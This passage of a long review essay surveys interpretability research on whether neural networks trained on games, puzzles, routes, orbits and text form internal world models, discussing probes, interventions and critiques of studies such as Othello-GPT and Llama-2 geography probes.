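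An appendix to the paper states that the model trained on synthetic Othello games recovers the true world model. Nearly all the work on probes, interventions and neurons has studied this model, and the paper's results for it are some of the best behavioural evidence for a board in Othello-GPT. The abstract is misleading for Othello because it describes the networks' world models as "far less coherent than they appear" in all the domains the paper covers. Readers who know only the abstract could easily take the paper as evidence against the board.

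Earlier tests had already shown a difference between the two models. The championship model made far more illegal moves, and probes recovered its board less accurately. Vafa and colleagues nevertheless say that earlier tests showed the two performing similarly. Cao and colleagues cite the championship model to show that a network can predict legal moves and encode the board almost perfectly while probably memorising the statistics of its training sequences.

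Those illegal moves explain much of the collapse under detours. If a network has the championship model's 5.17% chance of an illegal choice at each move, and the errors are independent, it will complete only about 4% of 60-move games without an illegal move. That is close to the 5% of games that stayed legal when the researchers replaced a tenth of the moves at random. The perfect score without detours is more surprising, and is probably because a network that always plays the move it rates most probable stays very close to the games in its training data.

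The illegal moves are still errors, but the compression score of zero looks worse than it is, for two reasons. First, in the synthetic games every legal move is equally likely, so legal moves are nearly always well above the 1% threshold and illegal ones well below it. In tournament games, a legal but terrible move may have a probability near 1%, and a small change in the prediction can push it across the threshold. Second, the order of moves can give clues about who is playing and how well, so even an ideal predictor of human moves might respond to it.

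### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues devote most of their paper to a domain where the world model is a street map. Each training sequence gives a starting point and a destination, followed by a list of compass directions. The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way stretches of street. The state consists of the current intersection and the destination.

They trained separate transformers on three kinds of route: shortest paths between the ends of real taxi rides, shortest paths under simulated traffic, and random walks. Almost every next turn the networks predicted was legal. Given a new pair of endpoints, the networks produced a valid route 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path network were the shortest possible.

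| Training routes | Linear probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

These networks are a clear case of a readable state that doesn't determine behaviour, because they often make different predictions after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. In the shortest-path network, these failures were more common at intersections with more two-way streets.

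To show the problem visually, the researchers built a map from 6,400 routes generated by the random-walk network. Their method starts from the real intersections and uses real streets where possible. When a route makes an impossible turn, the method adds the false street that best fits the rest of the route. The resulting map is full of streets that cross over others or run in a different direction from their label. As a control, the researchers randomly corrupted valid routes at the same rate as the network's errors. This produced a much cleaner map, so the network's errors are not just random. The map shows which streets would make those errors consistent with one another, but the method doesn't imply that the network stores such a map.

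When the researchers forced detours by replacing a tenth of the turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell to 8% for the shortest-path network and 3% for the network trained with traffic. The random-walk network still completed every route, and it completed 74% when the researchers replaced three quarters of the turns.

The random-walk network is the interesting case, because its low compression score sits oddly beside its other results. The choice of threshold turns out to matter a great deal. A turn with a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after another counts as a failure, even though the two predictions are nearly the same. In a smaller set of trials, the researchers varied the threshold:

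| Threshold | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

They conclude that the network is incoherent at every setting, since no threshold makes all three scores perfect. That is true, but at a threshold of 0.01% the scores are 0.79, 1.00 and 0.97, which many people would call a good but imperfect map.

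Some of the remaining incoherence came from too little training. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) returned to the random-walk data in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* and found that performance was still improving after one pass through the data, where the original study had stopped. After six passes, an ordinary transformer of a somewhat different shape reached a compression score of 0.65 and completed 85% of routes when three quarters of the turns were replaced.

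They then added a second training task. Besides predicting the next turn, the network had to produce internal vectors that let a small helper network predict the next vector from only the current vector and the turn taken. An ordinary transformer can use the whole list of turns at every step, so it doesn't particularly need to gather everything relevant into one vector. The extra task encourages it to do so. Compression rose to 0.71, and the share of completed detour routes rose to 95%.

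Predicting several turns ahead is another possible remedy, but the evidence is mixed. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that it raises compression on the taxi routes. Teoh and colleagues found that it made routes more robust to detours but left compression unchanged at 0.64.

### Random games and human games

In both Othello and Manhattan, the networks trained on random sequences recovered more of the underlying state than those trained on purposeful ones. This makes sense because every legal move turns up regularly in random games, whereas strong players avoid many of them. Only the random games therefore clearly separate legal moves from illegal ones. Random games also reach strange positions where a rule based on good players' habits would fail, so training would correct it.

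In both domains, however, the random data sets were also much larger. The random-walk network trained on 91 million routes, and the shortest-path network on 2.9 million. To control for size in Othello, a network could be trained on only as many random games as the championship model had tournament games, but nobody has reported doing this.

Chess provides a partial check. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on data sets of several sizes, some made up of random games and others of games played by people or chess programs. They then searched for legal sequences of moves after which a network's top choice would be illegal. They considered only the top choice partly to avoid the probability threshold.

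No network made legal moves every time, and larger data sets helped with both kinds of game. Unlike in Othello, the networks trained on large sets of human or computer games at first seemed more reliable than those trained on random games. Much of this reliability disappeared when the games began with random openings unlike anything in the training data. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that these networks steer play back towards familiar positions, where the rules they have learned work. A network trained on good games can therefore appear to have learned the rules of the game until someone tests it on positions far enough from normal play.

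Training on the full set of legal moves at each step removes the preference for good moves, but even this did not produce a network that always made legal moves. Many networks also became unreliable once a game ran longer than any in the training data, although game length should make no difference to a network that relies only on the current board.

### Learning new tasks from a few boards

The tests so far concern the task the network learned in training. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether the board state also guides how the network learns new tasks. A scientist with a good theory can draw conclusions from a few observations, because the theory limits which conclusions are plausible. Similarly, a network that has learned the board should generalise according to it. Their method, which they call an inductive bias probe, examines only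 how the network generalises, whereas the probes described earlier read the network's activity.

To apply the method to Othello, the researchers give each board a random label, 0 or 1, so that different move orders leading to the same board share a label. They train the network briefly on 100 labelled examples, then record its outputs for move lists it has not seen with labels. They repeat this with 100 different sets of labels. Because the labels are random, no output for an unseen board is right or wrong, so the researchers look at which move lists get the same output.

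This leads to two scores, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. "Respecting state" is high if two lists that lead to the same board get the same answer. "Distinguishing state" is high if lists that lead to different boards don't consistently get the same answer. It is easy to do well on only one of them. For example, a network that gives every list the same answer gets a perfect score for respecting state but doesn't distinguish between any boards.

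Two random Othello games seldom reach the same board unless they contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could do well by ignoring order. To prevent this, the researchers used 210 orderings of the same ten opening moves, along with the shorter sequences that begin them.

They compared networks trained to predict Othello moves with untrained networks of the same design. Their transformer had 12 layers, four more than the original Othello-GPT. The recurrent networks (RNN and LSTM) and the two versions of Mamba, a newer design, carry a fixed-size state from one move to the next.

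| Network | Respecting state, untrained | Respecting state, pretrained | Distinguishing state, untrained | Distinguishing state, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Training on Othello did not improve the transformer's tendency to respect state, and it made the transformer worse at distinguishing states. In the other designs, training improved the score for respecting state but somewhat lowered the score for distinguishing states.

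The untrained transformer's high score is puzzling. It may score well because it roughly averages over the moves in its input, which makes it fairly insensitive to their order. The shorter lists in the test differ in which moves they contain, and that difference alone would separate many boards. The untrained RNN, which processes moves one at a time and is very sensitive to order, had the lowest score for respecting state.

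Vafa and colleagues then asked what the trained networks were using, if not the board. They divided pairs of different boards by whether the two boards had the same legal moves. The transformer's score for distinguishing state was 0.458 on pairs with the same legal moves and 0.625 on pairs with different ones, and the other networks showed the same pattern. The networks tended to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same next moves.

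They found something similar when they trained networks to output the whole board. The Mamba networks often got squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks seem to have recovered enough of the board to find the legal next moves.

This makes sense for a network trained only to predict the next move. Two boards with the same legal moves now may have different ones later, but a transformer can process the full list of moves played again at the next step, so its final layers can discard the difference. A comparison with untrained networks would strengthen the finding, because boards with the same legal moves may also be more alike in other ways.

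### Are random labels a fair test?

The probes and interventions suggest that Othello-GPT represents the board one square at a time, with a direction for what each square contains. A random label for a whole board has nothing to do with any single square. To see why this matters, suppose that a network has a perfect board of this kind, and that the new task reads it with a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₆₄*x*₆₄

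Here *x*ᵢ stands for the contents of square *i*, and the answer is 1 if the score is positive. If two boards differ in one disc, 63 of the 64 terms are the same, so the boards will usually get the same answer. The test counts this as a failure to distinguish states. The choice of openings makes the problem worse, because any two full ten-move openings fill the same squares, so their boards can differ only in disc colour.

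A network could avoid this penalty by storing an unrelated pattern for every complete board, but such a code would be nearly useless for Othello, because whether C4 is legal depends on a few lines of squares that the network needs to recognise on boards it has never seen. A person who learned that one board had the label 1 would probably guess 1 for a board that differed by one disc.

The general framework of Vafa and colleagues can accommodate this objection because it lets the researcher specify which functions of the state are plausible, for example only those that change smoothly as the state changes. For Othello, they allowed every function. A useful control would be to give a simple network the true contents of the 64 squares, train it on the same 100 labels, and measure how well it distinguishes states.

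The objection doesn't apply to the other score. A network that based its answers only on the board would give the same answer for any two move sequences that reach the same board, however the board was encoded. The transformer's score of 0.703 therefore means that other information, such as the latest move or the order of play, affected what it learned from the labels. The vector at the latest move carries such information, and with only 100 examples the transformer can easily learn to rely on it.

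The same paper contains a fairer test of a square-by-square code. The researchers trained the networks on three new tasks that depend on adding up squares: whether Black or White has more discs, whether Black has more discs in the top or bottom half, and a similar question about the edges.

| Task | Untrained transformer | Pretrained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
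| Black's balance between top and bottom | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Black's balance along the edges | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Learning to predict moves helped on all three tasks, and on the first it cut the error rate from about 25% to 4%. None of the answers can be deduced from the list of legal moves, so the network must have had more information about the board than it needed to predict the next move.

Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better inductive bias scores did better on these tasks. Their summary score is the value for respecting state divided by one minus the value for distinguishing it. The transformer's score fell from about 4.5 before training on Othello to 1.9 after, so by this measure training should have made it worse at the new tasks, but it became much better at them. The two experiments aren't fully comparable, since the new tasks provide a label after every move and inductive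 bias matters most when labels are scarce. Still, the result for random labels doesn't show that the transformer's board is useful only for choosing moves.

### Planets and the laws of motion

In the best-known experiment in the 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits makes the step from Kepler's discovery to Newton's. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applies to many other problems.

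They trained one on ten million simulated solar systems, each described by the positions of its bodies at regular intervals. Its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. But when they trained it further on small data sets whose answers depended on the true masses, positions and velocities, it did not generalise according to those quantities.

They also trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. For our own solar system they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. They then moved to thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to describe the forces it predicted. Newton's law is

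*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. Across five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and another was *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). Three of the five did not include distance at all. When the researchers gave the true state to a simple method that copies the answers of the most similar examples, the same search found Newton's law every time.

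The experiment shows that the forces the network predicted were wrong in a way that no simple law describes. The five formulas are not evidence of five laws inside the network, because symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if the predictions are poor, the formula will be arbitrary and will change from sample to sample.

A planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about its mass, which cancels out of the equation of motion when the sun is much heavier. The researchers reduced this problem by supplying two true forces from every test system. They also scaled the forces in the test on our solar system so that mass made no difference, and repeated the simulations with two bodies of similar mass. The results were still poor.

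*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), the main published reply, attributes the failure to how the network received its data. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word. The network therefore began training with no information about which bins were close together and had to learn this from the data. Liu and colleagues examined the released network and found that it had learned this only partly. The best linear readout of position from its word vectors had an *R*² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds of points. A network that can't recover distances accurately is unlikely to work out a force that depends on them.

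They trained new transformers on ordinary numbers instead of bins, and added a little noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. The result then depended on how many earlier positions the network could use. With 100, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, which is all that Newton's law requires, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (0.9).

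Liu and colleagues call these a Keplerian and a Newtonian world model, and regard only the Newtonian one as real understanding of the mechanism. The Keplerian network predicted orbits better over long periods, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise. For a single planet around a known sun, the ellipse and the planet's place on it determine the future as fully as its position and velocity do. So a network that tracks the ellipse is tracking the state, by the definition of state used for Othello, just as "mine" and "yours" describe the same board as "black" and "white". But the network lacks a law that would carry over to other problems.

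The reply shows that not all transformers fail in the way the original paper found, but it doesn't overturn the original test, because Liu and colleagues used probes and did not check how their networks learn new tasks. Their simulations were also simpler, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass, so the force depends only on the planet's current position, which the network receives directly. Without a baseline for how well the inputs alone predict the force, it is hard to tell how much of the 0.999, or of the 0.9 in the Keplerian network, comes from what the network learned.

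## Do networks trained on other games and puzzles also track the state?

Nearly all the evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board internally comes from the synthetic model. The championship model, which learned from human games, was less accurate and less consistent. Either human games are a poor way to learn the rules, or the championship model had too few of them. Chess is a good test of which explanation is right, because billions of human games are available online.

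### Chess from human games

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers on 16 million games from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the larger Othello tournament archive. The networks read and predict ordinary chess notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time. In this notation, "Nf3" gives a knight's destination but not its starting square. The larger network's moves were legal 99.8% of the time.

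Each square can be empty or hold one of six types of piece in either colour, so the linear probes had 13 possible answers. Karvonen trained separate probes for White's and Black's turns, which let them use the relative encoding. Other probes classified players as weak (a rating below 1550) or strong (above 2050).

| Linear probe accuracy | 8 layers | 16 layers | 16 layers, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
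| Contents of each square | 99.1% | 99.6% | 74.7% |
| Weak or strong player | 88.6% | 90.5% | 69.3% |

At 99.6%, the probe gets about one square wrong in every four boards. The random network was too lenient a control in Othello and may be here too, so the interventions matter more. Karvonen subtracted the direction for a piece the network was about to move, on its square, and sampled new moves. In the larger network, 92.0% of these were legal with the piece gone. Without the edit, only about 41% would have been, mostly because the network kept moving that piece.

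The edited network did more than avoid the deleted piece. Only 85.4% of its moves were legal on the real board, so at least 6.6% were legal only with the piece removed, such as moves onto its square.

In human games, the state behind the data includes the players as well as the board, and the network also uses its estimate of the players' skill. Karvonen subtracted the network's average activity in games by weak players from its average in games by strong players, and added the result to the residual stream. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the larger network's score against a chess program from 16.7% to 43.2%. The network had apparently been predicting weak play in such games, since the skill probe labelled 99.4% of them as weak.

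Balogh and Jelasity were more sceptical, although one of their networks was trained on the same collection of Lichess games. When that network played an opponent that chose moves to make the board probe fail, only 19% of the network's illegal moves would have been legal on the board the probe found. The network's errors therefore seldom came from mistakes in that board. Balogh and Jelasity concluded that the probed board plays no causal role in most of their networks.

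However, they probed the last layer, where the board should have little further effect on the move. Karvonen's edits to the 8-layer network show this. Editing only the fifth layer made 85.5% of moves legal on the edited board, whereas editing only the last layer made 42.5% legal, hardly more than with no edit. The board may therefore have determined the move in an earlier layer even if it has no effect in the last one.

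### Othello with pretrained language models

The chess results show that a network can learn to represent the board from human games and use that representation, but they don't show why the championship model did badly at Othello. Better evidence comes from *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, in which Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, on various numbers of Othello games. They tested versions with and without earlier training on ordinary text. The table shows how often GPT-2's top choice of move was illegal without that earlier training.

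| Training games | Human games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.8% | 49.2% |
| 20,000 | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| About 113,000 | 5.6% | |
| 200,000 | | 13.6% |
| 2 million | | 10.4% |
| About 24 million | | Below 0.1% |

With 20,000 games, all seven models made fewer illegal moves when trained on human games than on random ones. Without training on text, all seven also did better with 113,000 human games than with two million random ones. The championship model's high error rate therefore seems to come from too little data, as Karvonen suspected. But each model was tested on the same kind of games it had trained on, and human games may be easier because they stay close to familiar positions. These figures also cover only illegal moves, so they don't show whether more human games would fix the championship model's inconsistency.

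Earlier training on text usually made the models worse at Othello, although every version had an error rate below 0.1% with the full set of random games. Asking for two moves in a row raised the error rate to between 2.8% and 6.2%. This is puzzling, because after a legal first move, predicting the second is just another next-move prediction.

Yuan and Søgaard base their main claim on "unsupervised grounding", in which they say the models reach up to 99% accuracy. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. The test compares two networks with each other, although "grounding" usually means connecting symbols to the things they stand for. It looks for a linear map *W* that makes *W***x** resemble **y**, where **x** and **y** are vectors from the last layers of the two networks. In the supervised version, the researchers supply pairs of vectors from the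 same point in the same game. In the unsupervised version, they train *W* so that a classifier can't tell the mapped vectors from those of the second network, then refine the match. The score is the average cosine similarity between the matched vectors.

This calculation doesn't use the true board. Two networks could score highly because both represent the position, but also because both represent the move number or which squares have been played. The paper's unsupervised similarities range from 72.6% to 97.2%, so none reaches 99%. They also come from models trained on only 20,000 games. After training on that many random games, the compared models' top choices were illegal 27% to 38% of the time, so a high similarity doesn't require an accurate representation of the board.

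The study shows that many kinds of transformer can learn to make legal Othello moves, but it is weaker evidence that they represent the board internally than the original probes and interventions were.

### One network, several rule sets

*MetaOthello* trained each network on equal numbers of random games from two rule sets, without labelling which rules each game followed. Edits that use one game's directions also work on the other game's board, which suggests a shared representation. Some overlap is unsurprising, though, since two games that agree about most squares should lead to similar probes.

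A harder test paired ordinary Othello with a copy in which the researchers had shuffled the words for the squares. The probe directions for the two versions were no more alike than chance, with a cosine similarity of 0.03. Rotating one set to match the other as closely as possible raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. The researchers then fitted one rotation to the network's activity and tested it on new games. When they gave the network an ordinary game and rotated its activity at any one layer except the last, it predicted the correct moves in the shuffled vocabulary almost perfectly. Without the rotation, its predictions were much worse than random guessing. The network had evidently learned the same arrangement of directions for both versions, although the individual directions differed.

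The same sequence of moves can be legal in both ordinary Othello and the variant that flips only the outermost trapped discs, but lead to different boards. The network handles such cases with a small circuit in which neurons in the fourth layer respond to the squares where the two games differ, and one attention head in the fifth layer passes this information on.

The researchers tested the circuit on moves that are legal in only one of the two games. Normally, 48% of the probability on these moves went to those legal in ordinary Othello. Steering the circuit towards ordinary Othello raised that share to 68%, and steering it towards the variant cut it to 1%. Steering the next most relevant head in the fifth layer had no effect.

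The network did not keep two boards for every pair of games. The variant that removes trapped discs also allows a move next to any of the player's own discs. On move lists that were legal in both this variant and ordinary Othello, probes read the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy and the variant's board with about 67%. Of 20 million random games of the variant, only about 19 would still be legal in ordinary Othello at move 10, so keeping both boards would hardly have improved the network's predictions. The researchers tested only pairs of games in equal proportions, and only one size of network.

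### Sudoku

In these games, the network has to work out the position from the moves. In Sudoku, the input already includes the contents of every filled cell, so the question is how the network organises that information. A solver must fill a nine-by-nine grid so that each row, column and three-by-three box contains every digit from 1 to 9 once.

In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles. The transformer solved 97.5% of new puzzles. They then trained three sets of linear probes on its activity just after the starting digits.

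| Question for the probe | Number of probes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Which digit is in this cell? | 81 | 80% |
| Could this digit go in this cell? | 729 | 100% |
| Is this digit already in this row, column or box? | 243 | 100% |

The second result follows from the third. For a given digit and empty cell, let *r*, *c* and *b* be 1 if the digit is already in the cell's row, column or box, and 0 otherwise. The digit can go in the cell only if all three are 0, which a weighted sum can test:

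½ − (*r* + *c* + *b*) > 0

These three numbers don't determine which digit is in a filled cell. If the cell's row, column and box each contain a 5, the cell itself could be the 5, or the 5s could all be in other cells.

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because one could answer the row, column and box questions by adding up entries in the input. The 80% is more informative, because it shows that the contents of individual cells, which the input gives directly, are harder to read from the network than the facts that decide where digits can go. This may be partly because the residual stream has 576 numbers, while there are 729 combinations of cell and digit.

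Kniazev and Fijalkow also edited the network's activity to encode its preferred digit as already present in the row, column and box. This changed the top choice in about 99% of 300 cases at most layers. The Othello test was stricter because the new moves had to match the edited board. Still, for edits at the layers with the largest effects, about three quarters of the new top choices were legal on the original grid, so the edit did more than disrupt the network.

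The researchers also traced how the network fills a cell where only one digit is possible. By the last layer of neurons, the correct digit already scores highest among the nine for that cell in 98.8% of cases. One or two dedicated neurons per cell, 91 in all, then raise the scores of all nine digits there, which makes the network choose that cell. Switching off a cell's neurons cut the correct digit's probability by 59 percentage points and hardly affected the score of another cell that was ready to fill. The network thus has separate neurons applying the same exact rule to each of the 81 cells, much like the neurons that detect legal moves in Othello-GPT.

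### Mazes and Rubik's Cubes

Maze-solving transformers also receive the state directly, as a list of connections between neighbouring cells. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) found attention heads in the first layer that gather the two ends of each connection into one vector. They also used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activity into simpler components, to find components for individual connections.

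Changing these components made the networks choose paths as if the maze had changed, although adding a connection worked better than removing one. The networks could handle mazes with more connections than in training if the researchers added the extra ones internally. They failed when the same connections appeared in the input, so the longer input list seems to have caused the failure.

Earlier attempts to edit maze networks with linear probes had failed, and Spies and colleagues suggest an explanation based on one of their two networks. It represented each connection with two components, a general one for "a connection ends here" and a specific one, so editing along a probe's single direction would have disturbed both. An edit can therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong direction, even if the network uses the information.

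A network solving a Rubik's Cube is given the scrambled cube at the start but has to track the changes itself. In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) trained some transformers only to predict the moves of a shortest solution, and others also to predict the colour of every square after each move. Probes recovered the state of the cube more accurately from the second group than from the networks trained only on moves. When the researchers replaced the cube state encoded inside the networks with a different one, the second group also more often predicted a good move for the new state.

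The networks that learned to report the cube's state also solved more puzzles after further training by trial and error. Across 41 networks for the 2×2×2 cube, the correlation between probe accuracy and improvement was 0.80. For the standard cube it was 0.35, but it rose to 0.84 when the researchers left out the networks with the least accurate probes. These networks differed in how much they had been trained to report the cube's state, which could have improved both measures independently. In chess, Balogh and Jelasity found that training networks to report the board made almost no difference to how easily an opponent could force them to make illegal moves.

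### Looking ahead in chess

A player may also need to represent positions that have not yet arisen. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looks for such representations in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. It studies only the program's move-choosing network, without the usual search through possible continuations. The network receives the current board, so it doesn't have to track past moves. It could choose a move using only heuristics based on patterns on the board, without working out what would follow.

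"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tested the chess network Leela on about 22,500 puzzles that it could solve and a weaker network could not. In each, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player moves again. For each puzzle, the researchers also made a slightly altered position, then copied activity from it into Leela's processing of the original, one square at a time. Copying the activity for the square where the player's second move would land often made Leela worse at choosing the first move. In the tenth layer, the average effect was enough to lower the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. Copying the activity for most other squares had much less effect.

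One attention head carries information from that future square back to the square of the first move. Setting a single number in its attention pattern to zero had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the destination of the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found similar but weaker signs of moves further ahead, up to the seventh move, counting both players' moves. It also found that Leela considers alternative lines of play. The mechanisms varied greatly with the type of position.

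Leela doesn't always play the move it finds by looking ahead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off its preferred move after each layer and found thousands of puzzles in which a middle layer had the right answer but the final output did not. The signs of look-ahead were still present in these puzzles. Most required a sacrifice, and the last layers tended to replace it with a quieter, safer move. When the researchers steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of them. Leela therefore combines look-ahead with learned tendencies that can override it, so neither reading fits it neatly.

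### What the networks have in common

The networks that predict moves or solutions from a sequence differ in their data, their rules and the form of their representations:

| Domain | Training data | Layers | Is the current state in the input? | What the network represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human games | 8 or 16 | No | The piece on each square |
| Othello variants | Random games under two rule sets | 8 | No | The contents of each square |
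| Rubik's Cube | Shortest solutions | 8 or 16 | Only at the start | The colour of each square |
| Sudoku | A solver's steps | 8 | Yes | The digits in each row, column and box |
| Mazes | Shortest paths | 6 | Yes | Connections between cells |

Chess and the Othello variants are the closest parallels to Othello-GPT, because in both the network never receives the board position. The results on Sudoku and mazes mainly show that networks rearrange information they already have into a form that suits the task.

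In every case, the researchers could calculate the true state before they looked for it in the network. They needed it to label the examples for their probes and to decide which moves an edit should produce. Even in the maze study, where the autoencoder found components without labels, the researchers used the true connections to identify the relevant ones. But knowing the state didn't tell them how the network would represent it. A researcher who tested only for the digit in each Sudoku cell, or only for black and white discs in Othello, would have found a poor representation and might have concluded that the network did not track the state.

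## What has been found inside large language models?

A short program can calculate the true state of a game or puzzle, but nobody can write such a program for ordinary text. The situation in "Anna put the keys in the drawer and left for work," for example, includes where the keys are, where Anna is, where she would look for the keys tonight, and perhaps whether the drawer has a lock. There is no full list of the facts a text implies, so researchers have to pick a few to test for.

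Probes and interventions, the main tools used to study Othello-GPT, work less well on language models. A probe can find only what someone thought to label, and interventions are hard to check because, after most changes to a story, nobody can say exactly which words should come next. Lists of Othello moves also don't give the colours of the discs, whereas the text used to train language models includes many facts explicitly, such as Wikipedia's coordinates for thousands of towns.

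Some researchers have probed large language models for facts that are easy to label, such as places and dates. Others have traced how a model arrives at its answer on a narrow task.

### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, represents where places are in the world. They gave the models 39,585 place names, recorded the residual stream at the end of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude. They also trained probes for places within the United States and New York City, and for dates such as the year a historical figure died.

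In the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the probes' *R*² was 0.91 for the world, 0.86 for the United States and 0.36 for New York. Nonlinear probes were hardly better, and were worse for New York.

Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that a linear probe could produce such a map from a model that has none. Suppose the model represents only which country each place is in. Let *c*ₖ be 1 if the place is in country *k* and 0 otherwise, and let *L*ₖ be the latitude of that country's centre. Then

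latitude ≈ *L*₁*c*₁ + *L*₂*c*₂ + *L*₃*c*₃ + …

This is a weighted sum, so a linear probe can compute it. The model would supply a list of countries, and the probe would learn the geography from its own training labels.

To test this, the researchers trained probes with one country left out and then used them to predict the locations of places there. They scored each prediction by the share of other places the probe put closer to the true location, so random guessing scores 50% and a perfect map scores 0%. For the largest model, the average was 7% for countries in the probe's training data and 16% for countries left out. The probes tended to put a left-out country in the right direction from the others but not in the right position.

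Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model itself represents some geography. Regional features could have the same effect. If the model represents "Scandinavia", for example, a probe trained on Sweden and Denmark could roughly place Norway even if the model has no map. In New York, leaving out a whole borough raised the error score from 26% to 43%, which is not far from guessing.

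Garg later asked how well spelling alone predicts location. A place name often indicates the language of the region, and many of the New York entries contain a borough name or a number. Garg's baseline predicts location using only counts of the two- to four-character strings in each name. The last two columns below follow from that baseline and the published probe scores.

| Places | Floor from spelling (*R*²) | Probe, 7 billion parameters | Probe, 70 billion parameters | Headroom recovered, 7 billion | Headroom recovered, 70 billion |
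|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 69% | 77% |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 63% | 75% |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | Below the floor | 4% |

The probes of world and US places therefore recover 63% to 77% of the headroom, while the New York scores could come almost entirely from the names. The percentages are approximate because nobody can calculate the ceiling for a language model as one can for Othello. Garg set it to 1, which can only understate the probes' performance, but a better method of predicting from the names alone would raise the floor and lower the percentages.

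Garg's result rules out spelling as the main explanation at the scale of the world, but it doesn't resolve the objection about countries, because a model that encoded each place's location only by country would probably also score well above 0.61. The test with missing countries is better evidence on that objection, but its results are mixed.

There is also the question of whether a model uses the information a probe decodes from it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples. This might succeed with good enough equipment, but that would not mean the pond represents the word.

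Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron in the smallest Llama-2 model whose activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books, with a correlation of 0.77. They intervened on it by giving the model a title and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", and holding the neuron at different values. This changed the decade the model predicted for all three titles they tried. The test was very small, but it is direct evidence that the model uses a representation of time.

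In the sense that applies to Othello-GPT, a world model has to track a situation as it changes, as the board does with every move. Even a perfect map would not do this, because a town's coordinates stay the same however a text continues. Gurnee and Tegmark make this point themselves and describe their maps as ingredients of a world model. The evidence that a language model tracks a changing situation comes from studies like the one by Li, Nye and Andreas, in which a model's activity partly reflected which beakers were empty.

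Gurnee and Tegmark also suspected that the model doesn't use degrees and years as its own coordinates. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) re-examined their data with a probe that doesn't fix the target in advance. For 29,503 songs, books and films, it searched for smooth functions of the release date that a weighted sum of Llama-2's activity could predict. Together these functions trace a curve through the space of possible activity, with each date at its own point. In Othello-GPT, researchers similarly found a clear linear representation of the board only after replacing "black" and "white" with the network's own terms.

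### The state of a running program

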